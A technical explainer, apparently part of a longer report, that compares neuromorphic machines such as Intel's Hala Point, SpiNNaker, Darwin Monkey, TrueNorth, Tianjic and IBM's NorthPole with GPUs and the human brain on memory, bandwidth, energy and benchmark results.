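The preprint proposes to close the gap with at least ten stacked layers of neuromorphic circuits, connected by light. Its first target is a device with a billion neurons, about 1 percent as many as a human brain, that uses no more than 5 picojoules per synaptic operation and 500 watts in total. The device would use about a fortieth of the energy HBM4 needs just to move the data. Nobody has built such a device, and the preprint calls the design speculative.

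The preprint also estimates that brute force would take between 10,000 and a million GPUs, and calls that impractical. Cannell estimates that Nvidia's output in 2021 alone equalled about 5 million GPUs that could each do 1,000 trillion operations per second, so a buyer with enough money could reach the lower end of that range. The preprint's conclusion covers only brain simulation and leaves open whether AGI could come from larger language models or new algorithms, so it doesn't answer Byrnes's objection that an AGI need not simulate a brain.

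## Hala Point, SpiNNaker and Darwin Monkey: large machines that compute with spikes

Intel's Hala Point has 1.15 billion simulated neurons, and Darwin Monkey, at Zhejiang University in China, has more than 2 billion. Each consists of about a thousand flat chips, which store their synapses beside the circuits that use them and send one another spikes. SpiNNaker, an older machine at the University of Manchester, simulates the same kind of network in software on up to a million small processors.

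### How a Loihi 2 chip handles a spike

Hala Point uses Loihi 2, a chip that Intel introduced in 2021. According to *Event-driven Robust Fitting on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025), each chip has 128 cores, and each core can simulate up to 8,192 neurons. Each core updates its neurons one after another, which works because its circuits are far faster than a nerve cell. Its memory stores the state of every neuron, mainly a number called the membrane potential, after the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. It also stores the weight and delay of each synapse through which those neurons receive spikes.

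Neurons on a chip have to share wires, unlike neurons in a brain, so a spike on a chip is a small packet of data with a label that the receiving core uses to decode it (Yousefzadeh, 2025, *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays*). *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), which reports running a map of the fruit fly's brain on Intel's chips, describes the labels. For each neuron, the sending core stores the destination cores and an index number for each. The destination core uses that number to find a list of synapses in its own memory, so one packet can serve every synapse the neuron has in that core.

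The synapse circuits then read the listed weights and add each one to a running total for the neuron it leads to. In the next time step, the neuron circuits use these totals to update the potentials. For the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the simplest common type, the update is

new potential = λ × old potential + total input,

where λ is slightly less than 1, so the potential fades if no input arrives. With λ = 0.9 and an old potential of 0.6, inputs of 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.54 + 0.5 = 1.04. If the threshold is 1, the neuron sends a spike and its potential returns to zero. The core looks up the neuron's destinations, and the chip's network carries the packets there. All the cores finish one time step before any of them starts the next.

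Engineers call this event-driven computation, because the core reads weights only when a spike arrives. If every neuron in one layer of 2,048 connects to every neuron in a second layer of the same size, a GPU that multiplies the full matrix uses 4.2 million weights. If only a tenth of the first layer has spiked, the spiking chip reads 420,000. If the designers have also removed nine tenths of the connections, it reads 42,000, or 1 percent of the GPU's number. The saving applies to synapses, but every neuron's potential still has to fade a little in each step, so the chip does some work even when no neuron spikes.

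Loihi 2 supports more kinds of spikes than its predecessor. *Efficient Neuromorphic Signal Processing with Loihi 2* (2021) describes neurons that run short programs and send "graded" spikes, each of which carries a number. The chip multiplies each weight by the number that arrives, so it can also run networks whose neurons produce ordinary numbers. More elaborate neurons take up more memory, so fewer fit in a core.

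The chip can also change its weights while it runs. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) explains that a learning rule on Loihi can use only information available at the synapse, such as the recent spikes of the two neurons it joins. One well-known rule of this kind, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron spikes just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. To apply the rule, the core keeps a "trace" for each neuron, a number that jumps at every spike and then decays, so a high value means a recent spike. Loihi also accepts positive or negative reward signals, which a rule can combine with the traces. In Loihi 2, this signal can differ from one receiving neuron to the next, according to *Bio-realistic Neural Network Implementation on Loihi 2 with Izhikevich Neurons* (2023). This learning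 adds little traffic because everything the rule needs is already in the core.

### Hala Point beside a brain

Intel (2024) announced Hala Point in April 2024 as a research prototype. It holds 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven and draws at most 2,600 watts. The first one went to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. Sandia's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* describes the machine as a way for the laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration to try brain-based computing on a large scale.

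The table compares Intel's figures with estimates for the human brain from *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) of 86 billion neurons that each spike 0.7 times per second, and 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses. The brain has no memory bus or chip-to-chip links, so its bandwidth figures are converted from synaptic operations at one byte each and messages at 8 bytes each.

| | Hala Point | Human brain |
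|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.15 billion | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 128 billion | 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion |
| Synapses per neuron | 111 | 1,200 to 12,000 |
| Synaptic operations per second | 380 trillion | 70 trillion to 700 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 16,000 TB/s | 70 to 700 TB/s |
| Bandwidth between cores | 3,500 TB/s | 560 to 5,600 TB/s, with a message for every synapse |
| Bandwidth between chips | 5 TB/s | 0.5 TB/s, with a single message for every spike |
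| Power | up to 2,600 W | 20 W |

Hala Point can perform synaptic operations about as fast as a whole brain, but it stores at most about a thousandth as many synapses. It matches the brain's rate by using each synapse up to 3,000 times per second. Storing 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 Hala Points, which would contain 900,000 chips and draw 2 megawatts. About 350 Rubin GPUs could also store them, but would read them far more slowly. Olin-Ammentorp argues on similar grounds that neuromorphic engineers should worry less about making multiplication more efficient, which the chip industry already pursues, and more about dense, inexpensive memory.

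Intel compares Hala Point's neuron count with that of an owl's brain or a capuchin monkey's cortex, but neurons are easier to supply than the memory needed to connect them. The fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, which by those counts would fit easily on one Loihi 2 chip. The fly simulation needed 12 chips because the irregular wiring of a real brain quickly fills the memory that stores addresses and connection lists.

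Hala Point uses 6.8 picojoules per synaptic operation at full power and full speed. Ma and Patterson estimate that a GPU uses about 24 picojoules just to read one byte from HBM4, so keeping the weights in place saves energy, although a GPU can spread the energy of each read over a batch of users. The brain uses much less than Hala Point, a few tenths of a picojoule or less per synaptic operation.

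Intel also says that Hala Point can do 20 quadrillion operations per second on conventional neural networks, at more than 15 trillion per second per watt. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), compares Loihi 2's 15 trillion with 5.65 trillion for an Nvidia H100. The 20 quadrillion evidently includes multiplications by zero that Hala Point skips, since it is about fifty times the 380 trillion synapses that Intel says the machine can process per second. Intel measured it on a network of 14,784 layers with 2,048 neurons each, after removing nine tenths of the connections and making a tenth of the neurons active. The input was random noise, so the test measured speed and power on a network that did no useful task. On paper, one Rubin GPU does 17.5 quadrillion one-byte operations per second.

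### The edge of the chip again

Hala Point's memory bandwidth averages 13.9 TB per second for each Loihi 2 chip, which has an area of 31 square millimetres. A whole Rubin GPU has 19.2 TB per second at Nvidia's current rating. Hala Point's bandwidth between chips averages 4.3 GB per second per chip, so it can read its memory 3,200 times as fast as its chips can exchange data. For Rubin GPUs in one rack, the factor is about six. All 1,152 Loihi 2 chips together have less than twice the link bandwidth of a single Rubin GPU.

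Sparse spikes need much less bandwidth than the numbers in an ordinary network, so the narrow links do not slow the machine when it runs at the speed of a human brain. If Hala Point's neurons spiked 0.7 times per second, sending each spike to one other chip would take 6 GB per second, about a thousandth of what the links can carry. Intel advertises that Hala Point can run all its neurons at 20 times the speed of a human brain. At that speed, the links could carry each spike to 39 other chips on average, while each neuron has 111 synapses. A packet that passes through several chips uses capacity at every crossing, which reduces the number of chips each spike can reach. The programmer therefore has to place neurons that communicate a lot on the same chip.

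The limit is much tighter for a network whose neurons send numbers at every step. Hala Point can update neurons 240 trillion times per second, and if each update sent one byte to another chip, the links could carry only 2 percent of those bytes. Yousefzadeh reports that the network inside a chip never limited the speed of Loihi, SpiNNaker or two other platforms, because each packet sets off so much work on arrival. Both findings fit the difference in bandwidth, which is 700 times higher inside the chip than on the links outside it.

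### Darwin Monkey and DarwinWafer

Zhejiang University presented Darwin Monkey in August 2025. By the university's figures, it has 960 Darwin3 chips in 15 servers, more than 2 billion neurons, more than 100 billion synapses and a typical power draw of about 2,000 watts. The university compares it to a macaque, whose brain has about 6 billion neurons. The machine has about 50 synapses per neuron, even fewer than Hala Point. The university says the machine has run models of the brains of a roundworm, a zebrafish, a mouse and a macaque at various scales, as well as a brain-inspired version of the Chinese language model DeepSeek, which solved reasoning and mathematics problems and wrote text.

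The university's chip designers regard the links between chips as the main obstacle to larger machines. *DarwinWafer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) argues that connecting packaged chips through a circuit board worsens bandwidth, delay and energy use by several orders of magnitude, and cancels most of the energy that spiking saves inside each chip. The delays also disturb learning rules that depend on the exact timing of spikes.

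They address this by mounting 64 Darwin3 chips on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across, which carries the fine wiring between them. Because they test the chips before mounting them, a defective chip need not ruin the wafer. Cerebras, by contrast, makes the wafer itself into the processor. The Darwin3 chips run on separate clocks and pass spikes by request and acknowledgement, while a hierarchy of controllers keeps the whole wafer on the same time step.

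The result has 150 million neurons and 6.4 billion synapses, draws about 100 watts and stays between 34 and 36 °C. Zhu and colleagues report that it uses 4.9 picojoules per synaptic operation and has a peak speed of 64 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed on 100 watts would mean using 1.6 picojoules per operation, so the energy and speed figures must apply to different conditions.

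The team used the wafer to simulate animal brains. Each chip had room for two zebrafish brains. Their connections matched the reference data with a rank correlation of 0.896, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was only 0.645 for a mouse brain spread over 32 chips. Those chips have room for about 43 synapses per neuron, so the simulated mouse brain lacks most of the connections of a real one.

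Fifteen such wafers would have as many chips as Darwin Monkey and, if the workloads are comparable, draw about 1,500 watts instead of 2,000. That is a modest saving given the claim that the chips lost most of their efficiency on the circuit board. Wafers also have to exchange data through a controller and standard network connections such as 100-gigabit Ethernet, which carries 12.5 GB per second.

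### SpiNNaker

SpiNNaker gives up some efficiency to make programming easier. Each chip has 18 small general-purpose ARM processors that simulate neurons in software, so researchers can try any type of neuron or learning rule without new circuits. A board has 48 chips, and the largest machine has up to a million processors. A processor sends each spike once, as a packet. The router on each chip looks up the packet's source in a table and copies the packet only where the routes to its destinations split.

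The successor, SpiNNaker 2, adds dedicated arithmetic circuits to the ARM processors. SpiNNcloud Systems sells it, and Sandia, which houses Hala Point, received a machine with about 175,000 processors in 2025. Katti and colleagues list the chip at 4.6 trillion operations per second and 0.72 watts. In a test that Yousefzadeh cites, it ran a small, fully connected network in 1 millisecond using 7.1 microjoules, compared with 3.4 milliseconds and 372 microjoules for the first Loihi.

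### A patch of cortex as a race track

Simulating a brain ought to be what spiking machines do best. A standard test is a model that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. That is about 3,900 synapses per neuron, far more than Hala Point or Darwin Monkey provides on average. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

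A team led by Sacha van Albada ran the model on SpiNNaker in 2018 and had to slow it to a twentieth of biological speed because the chip's designers had planned for longer time steps and fewer connections. A cluster of conventional processors ran it faster. Loading the network onto SpiNNaker took about 10 hours.

Knight and Nowotny (2018), in *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions*, ran the same model on four Nvidia GPUs. They used GeNN, a program from their own laboratory that writes GPU code for spiking networks. They simulated 10 seconds of activity and compared the firing rates, the regularity of the spikes and the correlations between neurons with those from a precise reference simulation. The differences were about as large as those between two reference runs with different random numbers.

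A Tesla V100, then a leading data-centre GPU, took 22 seconds to simulate the 10 seconds of activity, while SpiNNaker had needed 200. A GeForce 1050 Ti, a cheap gaming card, was also faster than SpiNNaker. The Jetson TX2, a 15-watt GPU module for robots and similar devices, used the least energy, at 0.30 microjoules per synaptic event, compared with an estimated 0.47 for the V100, 1.08 for an older Tesla K40c and 2.0 for the 1050 Ti. Knight and Nowotny list 5.9 microjoules for SpiNNaker and 4.4 for the conventional cluster. They measured three of the GPU systems at the mains socket, but had no local access to the V100, so they estimated its energy use from the card's own power readings.

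These results show that a general-purpose machine can outperform one built for spiking networks, even on a spiking network. Knight and Nowotny explain this with Liebig's law, the agricultural principle that the scarcest nutrient limits growth. A neuromorphic chip provides neurons, synapses and spike handling in fixed proportions, and a model that needs different proportions runs out of one while the others sit idle. SpiNNaker can trade one resource for another in software, but heavy spike traffic takes processor time away from simulating neurons.

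SpiNNaker soon caught up. In 2019, a better division of the work among the processors let it run the model at biological speed, as *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) reports, and it kept this up for 12 hours. No GPU could do so at the time. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, collected the later results. Their co-authors include Knight, Nowotny and SpiNNaker's designer, Steve Furber. A selection:

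| Year | Hardware | Seconds to simulate one second | Microjoules per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | One Tesla V100 | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 2022 | Two servers with AMD processors | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 2022 | IBM system with 345 reprogrammable chips | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2023 | One GeForce RTX 4090 | 0.27 | 0.074 |
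| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 reprogrammable boards | 0.05 | 0.048 |

The review's figures for the V100's speed and SpiNNaker's energy use in 2018 differ somewhat from Knight and Nowotny's. The reprogrammable chips are FPGAs, which engineers can rewire after manufacture. The two FPGA systems count as neuromorphic because their designers configured them for spiking networks. By 2023, one gaming GPU was more than three times as fast as the 12 SpiNNaker boards and used an eighth of the energy. The neuroAIx system was five times as fast as that GPU but used only a third less energy.

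Senk and colleagues point out that differences in manufacturing process distort the comparison. SpiNNaker's chips are made on a 130-nanometre process and the RTX 4090 on a 5-nanometre one. If speed rises with the number of transistors that fit on a chip, SpiNNaker's design made on a modern process would be faster than the GPUs. Nobody has yet confirmed this with a chip. SpiNNaker 2, made on a 22-nanometre process, should improve efficiency about tenfold.

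GPU simulations are also limited in speed because the program has to launch several operations in every time step. Each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds on the Nvidia system that the review cites. GeNN needs four launches, or at least 10 microseconds, to simulate 100 microseconds of activity, so it can't run much faster than ten times biological speed. BrainScaleS, a machine at Heidelberg University, gives each neuron its own analog circuit. It runs 10,000 times faster than biology and uses 0.012 microjoules per event, but only a reduced version of the cortical model currently fits on it.

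The benchmark is limited as a test of AI hardware because a machine can pass it without storing 300 million separate weights. Its statistics hardly change if every synapse of a given type has the same weight, and the machine can even generate the connections from random numbers as it runs. A trained network doesn't allow these shortcuts, because what it has learned is in its individual weights.

### A chip reported as 478 times faster than an Nvidia A100

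In July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported a much larger lead over GPUs in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026). The chip, from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reconstructed the folded surface of a brain from images rather than simulating neurons firing. Such reconstructions can help surgeons navigate and doctors look for early signs of Alzheimer's disease.

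The program starts from a simple surface and moves its points step by step until they follow the folds. A small neural network computes the direction and speed of the movement, and the program adjusts the length of each step to keep the error within a set limit. The network has to run many times, and each run uses the result of the previous one, so a GPU can do little of the work in parallel.

The Peking chip stores the network's weights in phase-change memristors, devices whose resistance depends on how much of their material is crystalline, and multiplies by them in place. It is a working example of the crossbar that Cannell described. *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) reports 2.12 milliseconds for one iteration. The complete process was 50 to 478 times faster than on an Nvidia A100, though these figures combine measurements and simulation.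 The advantage over specialised chips for the same kind of program was much smaller, at 4 to 36 times. According to Peking University, the highest figure is for cortical surface reconstruction.

Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, three generations before Rubin. The memristor chip's advantage also depends on the network being small enough to fit in its memristors. A language model also works step by step when it writes text, but it needs billions of weights, and the comparison with the A100 doesn't show that memristors can store that many accurately.

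### Language models and where the training happens

The most detailed language-model test on Loihi 2 is in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, by Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who included Intel researchers. The model they tested has 370 million weights, less than a hundredth as many as the yardstick model, and an unusual design that suits the chip. Each weight in its main matrices is −c, 0 or c, where c is a fixed number, so additions and subtractions replace nearly all the multiplications. Instead of a growing key-value cache, the model keeps a fixed number of running values, which Loihi 2 can store as neuron state. Its speed therefore stays the same as the text gets longer.

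About 35 percent of these weights are zero. Skipping them saves energy but no memory, because a list of the nonzero weights with their positions would take 7.5 times as much space as the full matrix. A brain's wiring is so sparse that such lists save memory, but a language model's matrices are usually much denser.

The researchers implemented one of the model's blocks on one chip and estimated the speed of the whole model from that. With 500 tokens of text and one user, they compared it with GPUs as follows:

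| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|
| 370 million weights, Loihi 2 (estimated) | 41.5 | 0.4 |
| Same model, Nvidia H100 | 13.4 | 10.1 |
| Conventional model of the same size, H100 | 22.4 | 5.5 |
| Conventional model, 400 million weights, Jetson Orin Nano | 14.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 500 million weights, Jetson Orin Nano | 13.4 | 0.8 |

The Jetson, a 15-watt GPU module for small devices, is the fairer comparison, and Loihi 2 is nearly three times as fast on about half the energy. The H100 figures are a poor measure of the hardware. At its full memory bandwidth, an H100 could read 370 million two-byte weights about 4,500 times per second, so at 13.4 tokens per second it was idle most of the time, probably because of fixed delays in launching many small operations. When reading a long prompt, the H100 was up to 13 times as fast as Loihi 2 and used less energy.

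The Loihi version averaged 39.8 percent on six standard tests, compared with 41.1 percent for a conventional model of the same size and 51.1 percent for a Qwen model with 500 million weights. Abreu and colleagues attribute much of Qwen's lead to better training.

All the models in this test learned their weights on conventional hardware, as nearly all networks on neuromorphic chips do. Katti and colleagues explain that most designers leave out training to keep the chip simple and to use the mature software for GPUs. Spikes also make training hard. Ordinary training relies on small changes to the weights, but a small change usually leaves an all-or-nothing spike unchanged, so training gives no indication of which change would help. Researchers get around this by treating the neuron's response as smooth during training. They then have to simulate the network over many time steps, which Yousefzadeh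 calls extremely slow on GPUs.

Learning rules on the chip avoid the simulation but use only the information available at each synapse. Improving a language model requires estimating how each weight in an early layer contributed to a wrong word many layers later, and a rule that uses local spikes and a shared reward provides only a weak signal of that. Such rules suit small adjustments, such as adapting a robot to a worn motor. Intel hopes that future neuromorphic language models will learn continuously from new data and make periodic retraining unnecessary, but Hala Point has not demonstrated this. Katti and colleagues expect the chips to be used first in sensors, drones and robots, and consider them unlikely to soon work beside Nvidia GPUs in data-centre racks.

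Loihi 2 is still the newest chip listed on Intel's neuromorphic research page, *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities*. *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one, with the brain's 20-watt power use as his benchmark.

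## TrueNorth, Tianjic and NorthPole: brain-inspired chips that took up ordinary neural networks

Intel and Zhejiang University built their machines mainly for spiking networks and ran ordinary neural networks on them as a second use. IBM also started with spikes in TrueNorth, a 2014 chip whose neurons could send nothing else, but dropped them in its successor, NorthPole, which it presented in 2023. Tsinghua University's Tianjic chip, from 2019, runs spiking and ordinary networks side by side, and its designers presented it as a step towards AGI.

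### TrueNorth's one-bit synapses

IBM built TrueNorth for SyNAPSE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that called for a processor with a million neurons. *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface*, published in *Science*, describes the chip as having 5.4 billion transistors, 4,096 cores, a million neurons and 256 million synapses. The chips connect edge to edge, so they can form a cortex-like sheet of any size.

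Each TrueNorth core has 256 input lines, 256 neurons and a crossbar with a synapse at each of the 65,536 crossings. Cannell's crossbar would store weights as analog conductances, but TrueNorth's is digital and stores a single bit, on or off, at each crossing. A spike on a line reaches every neuron whose crossing on that line is on. Its effect depends on the line's type, because each neuron has a short table with one strength for each type. A neuron therefore can't give each of its 256 inputs its own strength.

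Modha (2014), who led the project at IBM, reported that TrueNorth used 70 milliwatts and performed 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt. That is 22 picojoules per operation, about three times Hala Point's figure. If both of Modha's numbers describe the same workload, the chip performed 3.2 billion operations per second and used each synapse about 12 times per second. Much of its low power therefore came from running at roughly the speed of a brain, which left expensive silicon idle most of the time. IBM (2017) announced a 64-chip system for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, with 64 million neurons, 16 billion synapses and processors that used 10 watts in total.

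### Fitting a deep network to the chip

In 2015 Yann LeCun complained that spiking chips such as TrueNorth had never done well on the field's standard data sets, according to the blog post *Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry* (2015). The blogger thought this unfair, because the convolutional networks LeCun helped pioneer, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, had also gone two decades without beating the benchmarks.

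IBM's team responded by running convolutional networks on TrueNorth. *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing* (2016) explains how they got around the chip's one-bit synapses. Each neuron has a copy, and the two send the same spikes along separate lines, one with strength +1 and the other with strength −1. Switching on only the first line's synapse gives a weight of +1, switching on only the second's gives −1, and leaving both off gives 0. Because each input takes two lines, a core can receive only 128 different inputs.

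Such a network also needs special training on ordinary computers. The training program keeps a precise hidden value between −1 and 1 for each weight, but rounds it to −1, 0 or +1 when it runs the network. Small corrections accumulate in the hidden value until the rounded weight changes, and a small margin stops it from changing straight back. When calculating corrections, the program also treats each neuron's all-or-nothing response as gradual. If r is the distance of a neuron's total from its threshold, the program scales the correction by max(0, 1 − |r|). A neuron at r = 0.2 receives 80 percent of the correction, and one at r = 3 receives none.

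The method worked on modest image tasks. *Deep Versus Wide Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Recognition on Neuromorphic System* (2018) cites speeds of 1,200 to 2,600 images per second at 25 to 275 milliwatts. Energy use depended on the number of spikes, so *Structured Convolution Matrices for Energy-efficient Deep learning* (2016) reports networks trained so that fewer than a fifth of the neurons spiked on average. *A Self-Driving Robot Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2016) describes a robot steered by a convolutional network on a TrueNorth board, which was used partly because it could run on a battery.

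Mainstream deep learning was meanwhile moving to larger networks with more precise weights. The language model that IBM later adapted for NorthPole passes 4,096 numbers from one layer to the next. A TrueNorth neuron with 128 inputs could read only 1/32 of them, so each sum would have to be split over 32 cores, which could exchange their partial results only as spikes. TrueNorth also couldn't learn. *Advanced Computing and Related Applications Leveraging Brain-inspired Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) notes that its parameters could be changed only in software, off the chip.

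### Tianjic and the riderless bicycle

Jing Pei, Luping Shi and colleagues at Tsinghua published Tianjic in *Nature* in August 2019, in "Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture". They saw two routes to AGI: computer science, which had produced the networks that GPUs run, and neuroscience, which had produced spiking models closer to real nerve tissue. The two needed different hardware, which they thought was holding AGI back. A chip that could run both would let researchers combine them.

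Tianjic has 156 cores in a grid, according to *Brain-inspired global-local learning incorporated with neuromorphic computing* (2020), and about 40,000 neurons and 10 million synapses. Both kinds of network need the same steps, and the core reuses its circuits for them:

| Step | Ordinary network | Spiking network |
|---|---|---|
| Receive inputs | Numbers of several bits | Spikes, each 0 or 1 |
| Combine with weights | Multiply each input by its weight and add | Add the weights of inputs that spiked |
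| Produce output | Apply a simple function to the sum | Update the membrane potential and compare it with a threshold |
| Send | A number | A spike, if the potential crossed the threshold |

A programmer can set a core's input and output separately, so it can take in numbers and send out spikes, or the reverse. The two kinds of network can therefore exchange signals without another processor to translate.

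In the demonstration, one Tianjic chip controlled a bicycle fitted with a camera, a microphone, motion sensors and motors. A convolutional network detected people and obstacles. A second network, modelled on circuits that hold a position in memory, tracked the person to follow. A spiking network recognised spoken commands, and a small ordinary network kept the bicycle upright and steered it. A fifth network, partly spiking, used the results to choose the next action. The bicycle followed a person outdoors, steered round obstacles, rode over a speed bump, and turned or changed speed on command.

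The ride showed that one small chip can run several different networks at once and pass signals between them fast enough to control a moving vehicle, but it is weak evidence for the argument about AGI. Ordinary networks can also recognise spoken commands, so the ride doesn't show that the bicycle needed spikes. Each network did a narrow job its designers had prepared it for, and the bicycle did not learn new ones. The premise that the two routes need incompatible hardware is also doubtful, because GPUs run spiking networks well, as Knight and Nowotny had shown a year before the *Nature* paper.

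The group's 2020 paper on global-local learning combines ordinary error-driven training with local learning rules of the kind that Loihi 2 supports. No existing neuromorphic chip could do both at once, so the researchers simulated an extended Tianjic, cycle by cycle, to estimate what it would need. In 2022 the group presented TianjicX, which divides its cores among several tasks that start and stop independently, and tested it on a robot that played a game of cat and mouse. Its Tianmouc vision chip, published in *Nature* in 2024, sends accurate colour images along one channel and rapid changes along another, much as human vision separates detail from movement. None of this work tests whether a large hybrid network would be more general than a large ordinary one.

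### NorthPole keeps the memory and drops the spikes

IBM tried to get more computing out of the silicon in its next chip, NorthPole. In a report carried by StatNano (2023), Modha said the main aim was to greatly reduce TrueNorth's potential capital cost. NorthPole has 22 billion transistors on 800 square millimetres, about the largest chip its 12-nanometre manufacturing process can make. Its 256 cores each have 0.75 MB of SRAM and circuits that multiply ordinary eight-, four- or two-bit numbers. A separate 32 MB of SRAM holds data entering and leaving the chip.

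The host computer first loads all of a network's weights into the cores, where they stay, and then sends in an image or other input. Each core multiplies its share of the inputs by its own weights, and the cores pass partial sums and results to one another over four on-chip networks, with more than 4,096 wires crossing each core in each direction. The timing is fixed in advance, so no core has to wait for data. After the weights are loaded, only the inputs and final outputs enter or leave the chip.

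*Neural Inference at the Frontier of Energy, Space, and Time* (Akopyan, 2024) lists ten design principles for NorthPole and marks four as brain-inspired: low-precision numbers, an array of modular cores, memory near the computing circuits, and networks on the chip. The other six include specialisation in neural inference and wiring optimised for silicon. NorthPole has no spikes, thresholds or membrane potentials, so it loses the saving from working only when a spike arrives. Modha said in November 2025 that his team was "driven not so much by neuroscience", a remark he quotes from an article in *PNAS*.

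Rubin's memory is faster than NorthPole's, at 19.2 TB per second compared with 13. But NorthPole's memory is much smaller, so it can read all 192 MB in its cores about 68,000 times per second, while a Rubin GPU can read all of its HBM 67 times. NorthPole's arithmetic is also much slower, at about 208 trillion one-byte operations per second. By Erdil's formula, it needs a batch of only about 8 users before arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, compared with 456 on Rubin. NorthPole can therefore produce answers quickly and still keep its arithmetic circuits busy, as long as the network fits in its memory.

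### Image recognition

The first comparisons used networks that fit easily on one NorthPole chip. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 25 million weights, and the chip could hold several copies of it. On ResNet-50 and Yolo-v4, a network that finds objects in pictures, IBM reported 25 times the energy efficiency and 22 times the speed of Nvidia's V100, according to StatNano. The V100 is a fair comparison for the design because it is made on a similar 12-nanometre process, but it was six years old. NAND Research (2023) reports that NorthPole is five times as energy efficient as the newer H100, which is made on a 4-nanometre process.

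IBM also said NorthPole was about 4,000 times as fast as TrueNorth. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* repeats the figure but cautions that NorthPole's lower numerical accuracy makes its performance hard to compare properly.

These results hold for networks of tens of millions of weights. According to TweakTown's *IBM unveils NorthPole AI chip is 4000x faster than TrueNorth*, Modha told reporters at the launch, "We can't run GPT-4 on this", and said the chip was only for inference. He thought it could still serve many of the models that businesses need.

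### A language model on 16 chips

A year later, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 chips in one server. They gave each of the model's 14 layers its own chip and split the output layer over the last two. Weights, key-value cache and most of the numbers passing between layers had four bits. Each user's conversation had 1,024 tokens of prompt and 1,024 of answer. The table shows a selection of their results:

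| Processor | Cards | Users at once | Tokens per second per card | Milliseconds per token, each user | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole (12 nm) | 16 | 28 | 1,772 | 0.99 | 42.2 |
| Nvidia L4 (5 nm) | 1 | 64 | 1,381 | 46.3 | 19.2 |
| Nvidia A100 (7 nm) | 1 | 64 | 3,190 | 20.1 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia H100 (4 nm) | 1 | 16 | 3,347 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia H100 (4 nm) | 1 | 1 | 406 | 2.5 | 0.58 |

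IBM's headline claim that NorthPole is 72.7 times as energy-efficient as a GPU comes from comparing the first and last rows, in which NorthPole serves 28 users and the H100 serves one. When the H100 serves 16 users, NorthPole is about 9 times as efficient and still nearly five times as fast for each user. Compared with the L4, a low-power card for inference, NorthPole is only 2.2 times as efficient but 47 times as fast for each user.

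The GPU energy figures are also rough. Appuswamy and colleagues couldn't measure power at each batch size, so they used one figure per GPU throughout, 700 watts for the H100, and they acknowledge that this may understate the GPUs' efficiency. In Abreu and colleagues' test of a much smaller language model, an H100 serving one user drew about 130 watts, judging by the published speeds and energies. At that power, NorthPole's lead over the last row would be about 14 times, though a model with 3 billion weights probably keeps the GPU busier. The GPUs in Appuswamy's comparison also handled 16-bit numbers between layers, because his team knew of no GPU software for four-bit ones. The team attributes NorthPole's lead mainly to on-chip bandwidth and secondarily to precision.

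Some of the gap must come from software. At full bandwidth, an H100 could read the model's 1.5 GB of weights in 0.45 milliseconds, yet it took 2.5 milliseconds per token.

Even after these corrections, NorthPole did well for a chip made on an older process. Each use of a weight took about 4 picojoules, based on the card's power draw and counting prompt tokens as well as answers. That is less than Hala Point's 6.8 picojoules per synaptic operation and about a sixth of what HBM4 uses to deliver one byte. The comparison is loose because the operations differ, but it suggests that the saving from keeping weights in place does not depend on spikes. A spiking chip can still use less energy when it skips most of its synapses.

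The quantised model did about as well as the original on a test of writing Python programs, solving 29.2 percent of the problems within ten attempts, compared with 30.0 percent. IBM cut the training short because the aim was to measure the hardware. The training ran on other machines at 16-bit precision.

### A rack of 288 chips

DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, put 18 NorthPole servers into a rack that needs no liquid cooling and draws about 30 kilowatts. The rack's combined memory bandwidth is 3,700 TB per second, more than twice that of a Vera Rubin rack. However, the NorthPole rack's cores store only 55 GB, a fifth of what one Rubin GPU holds in HBM.

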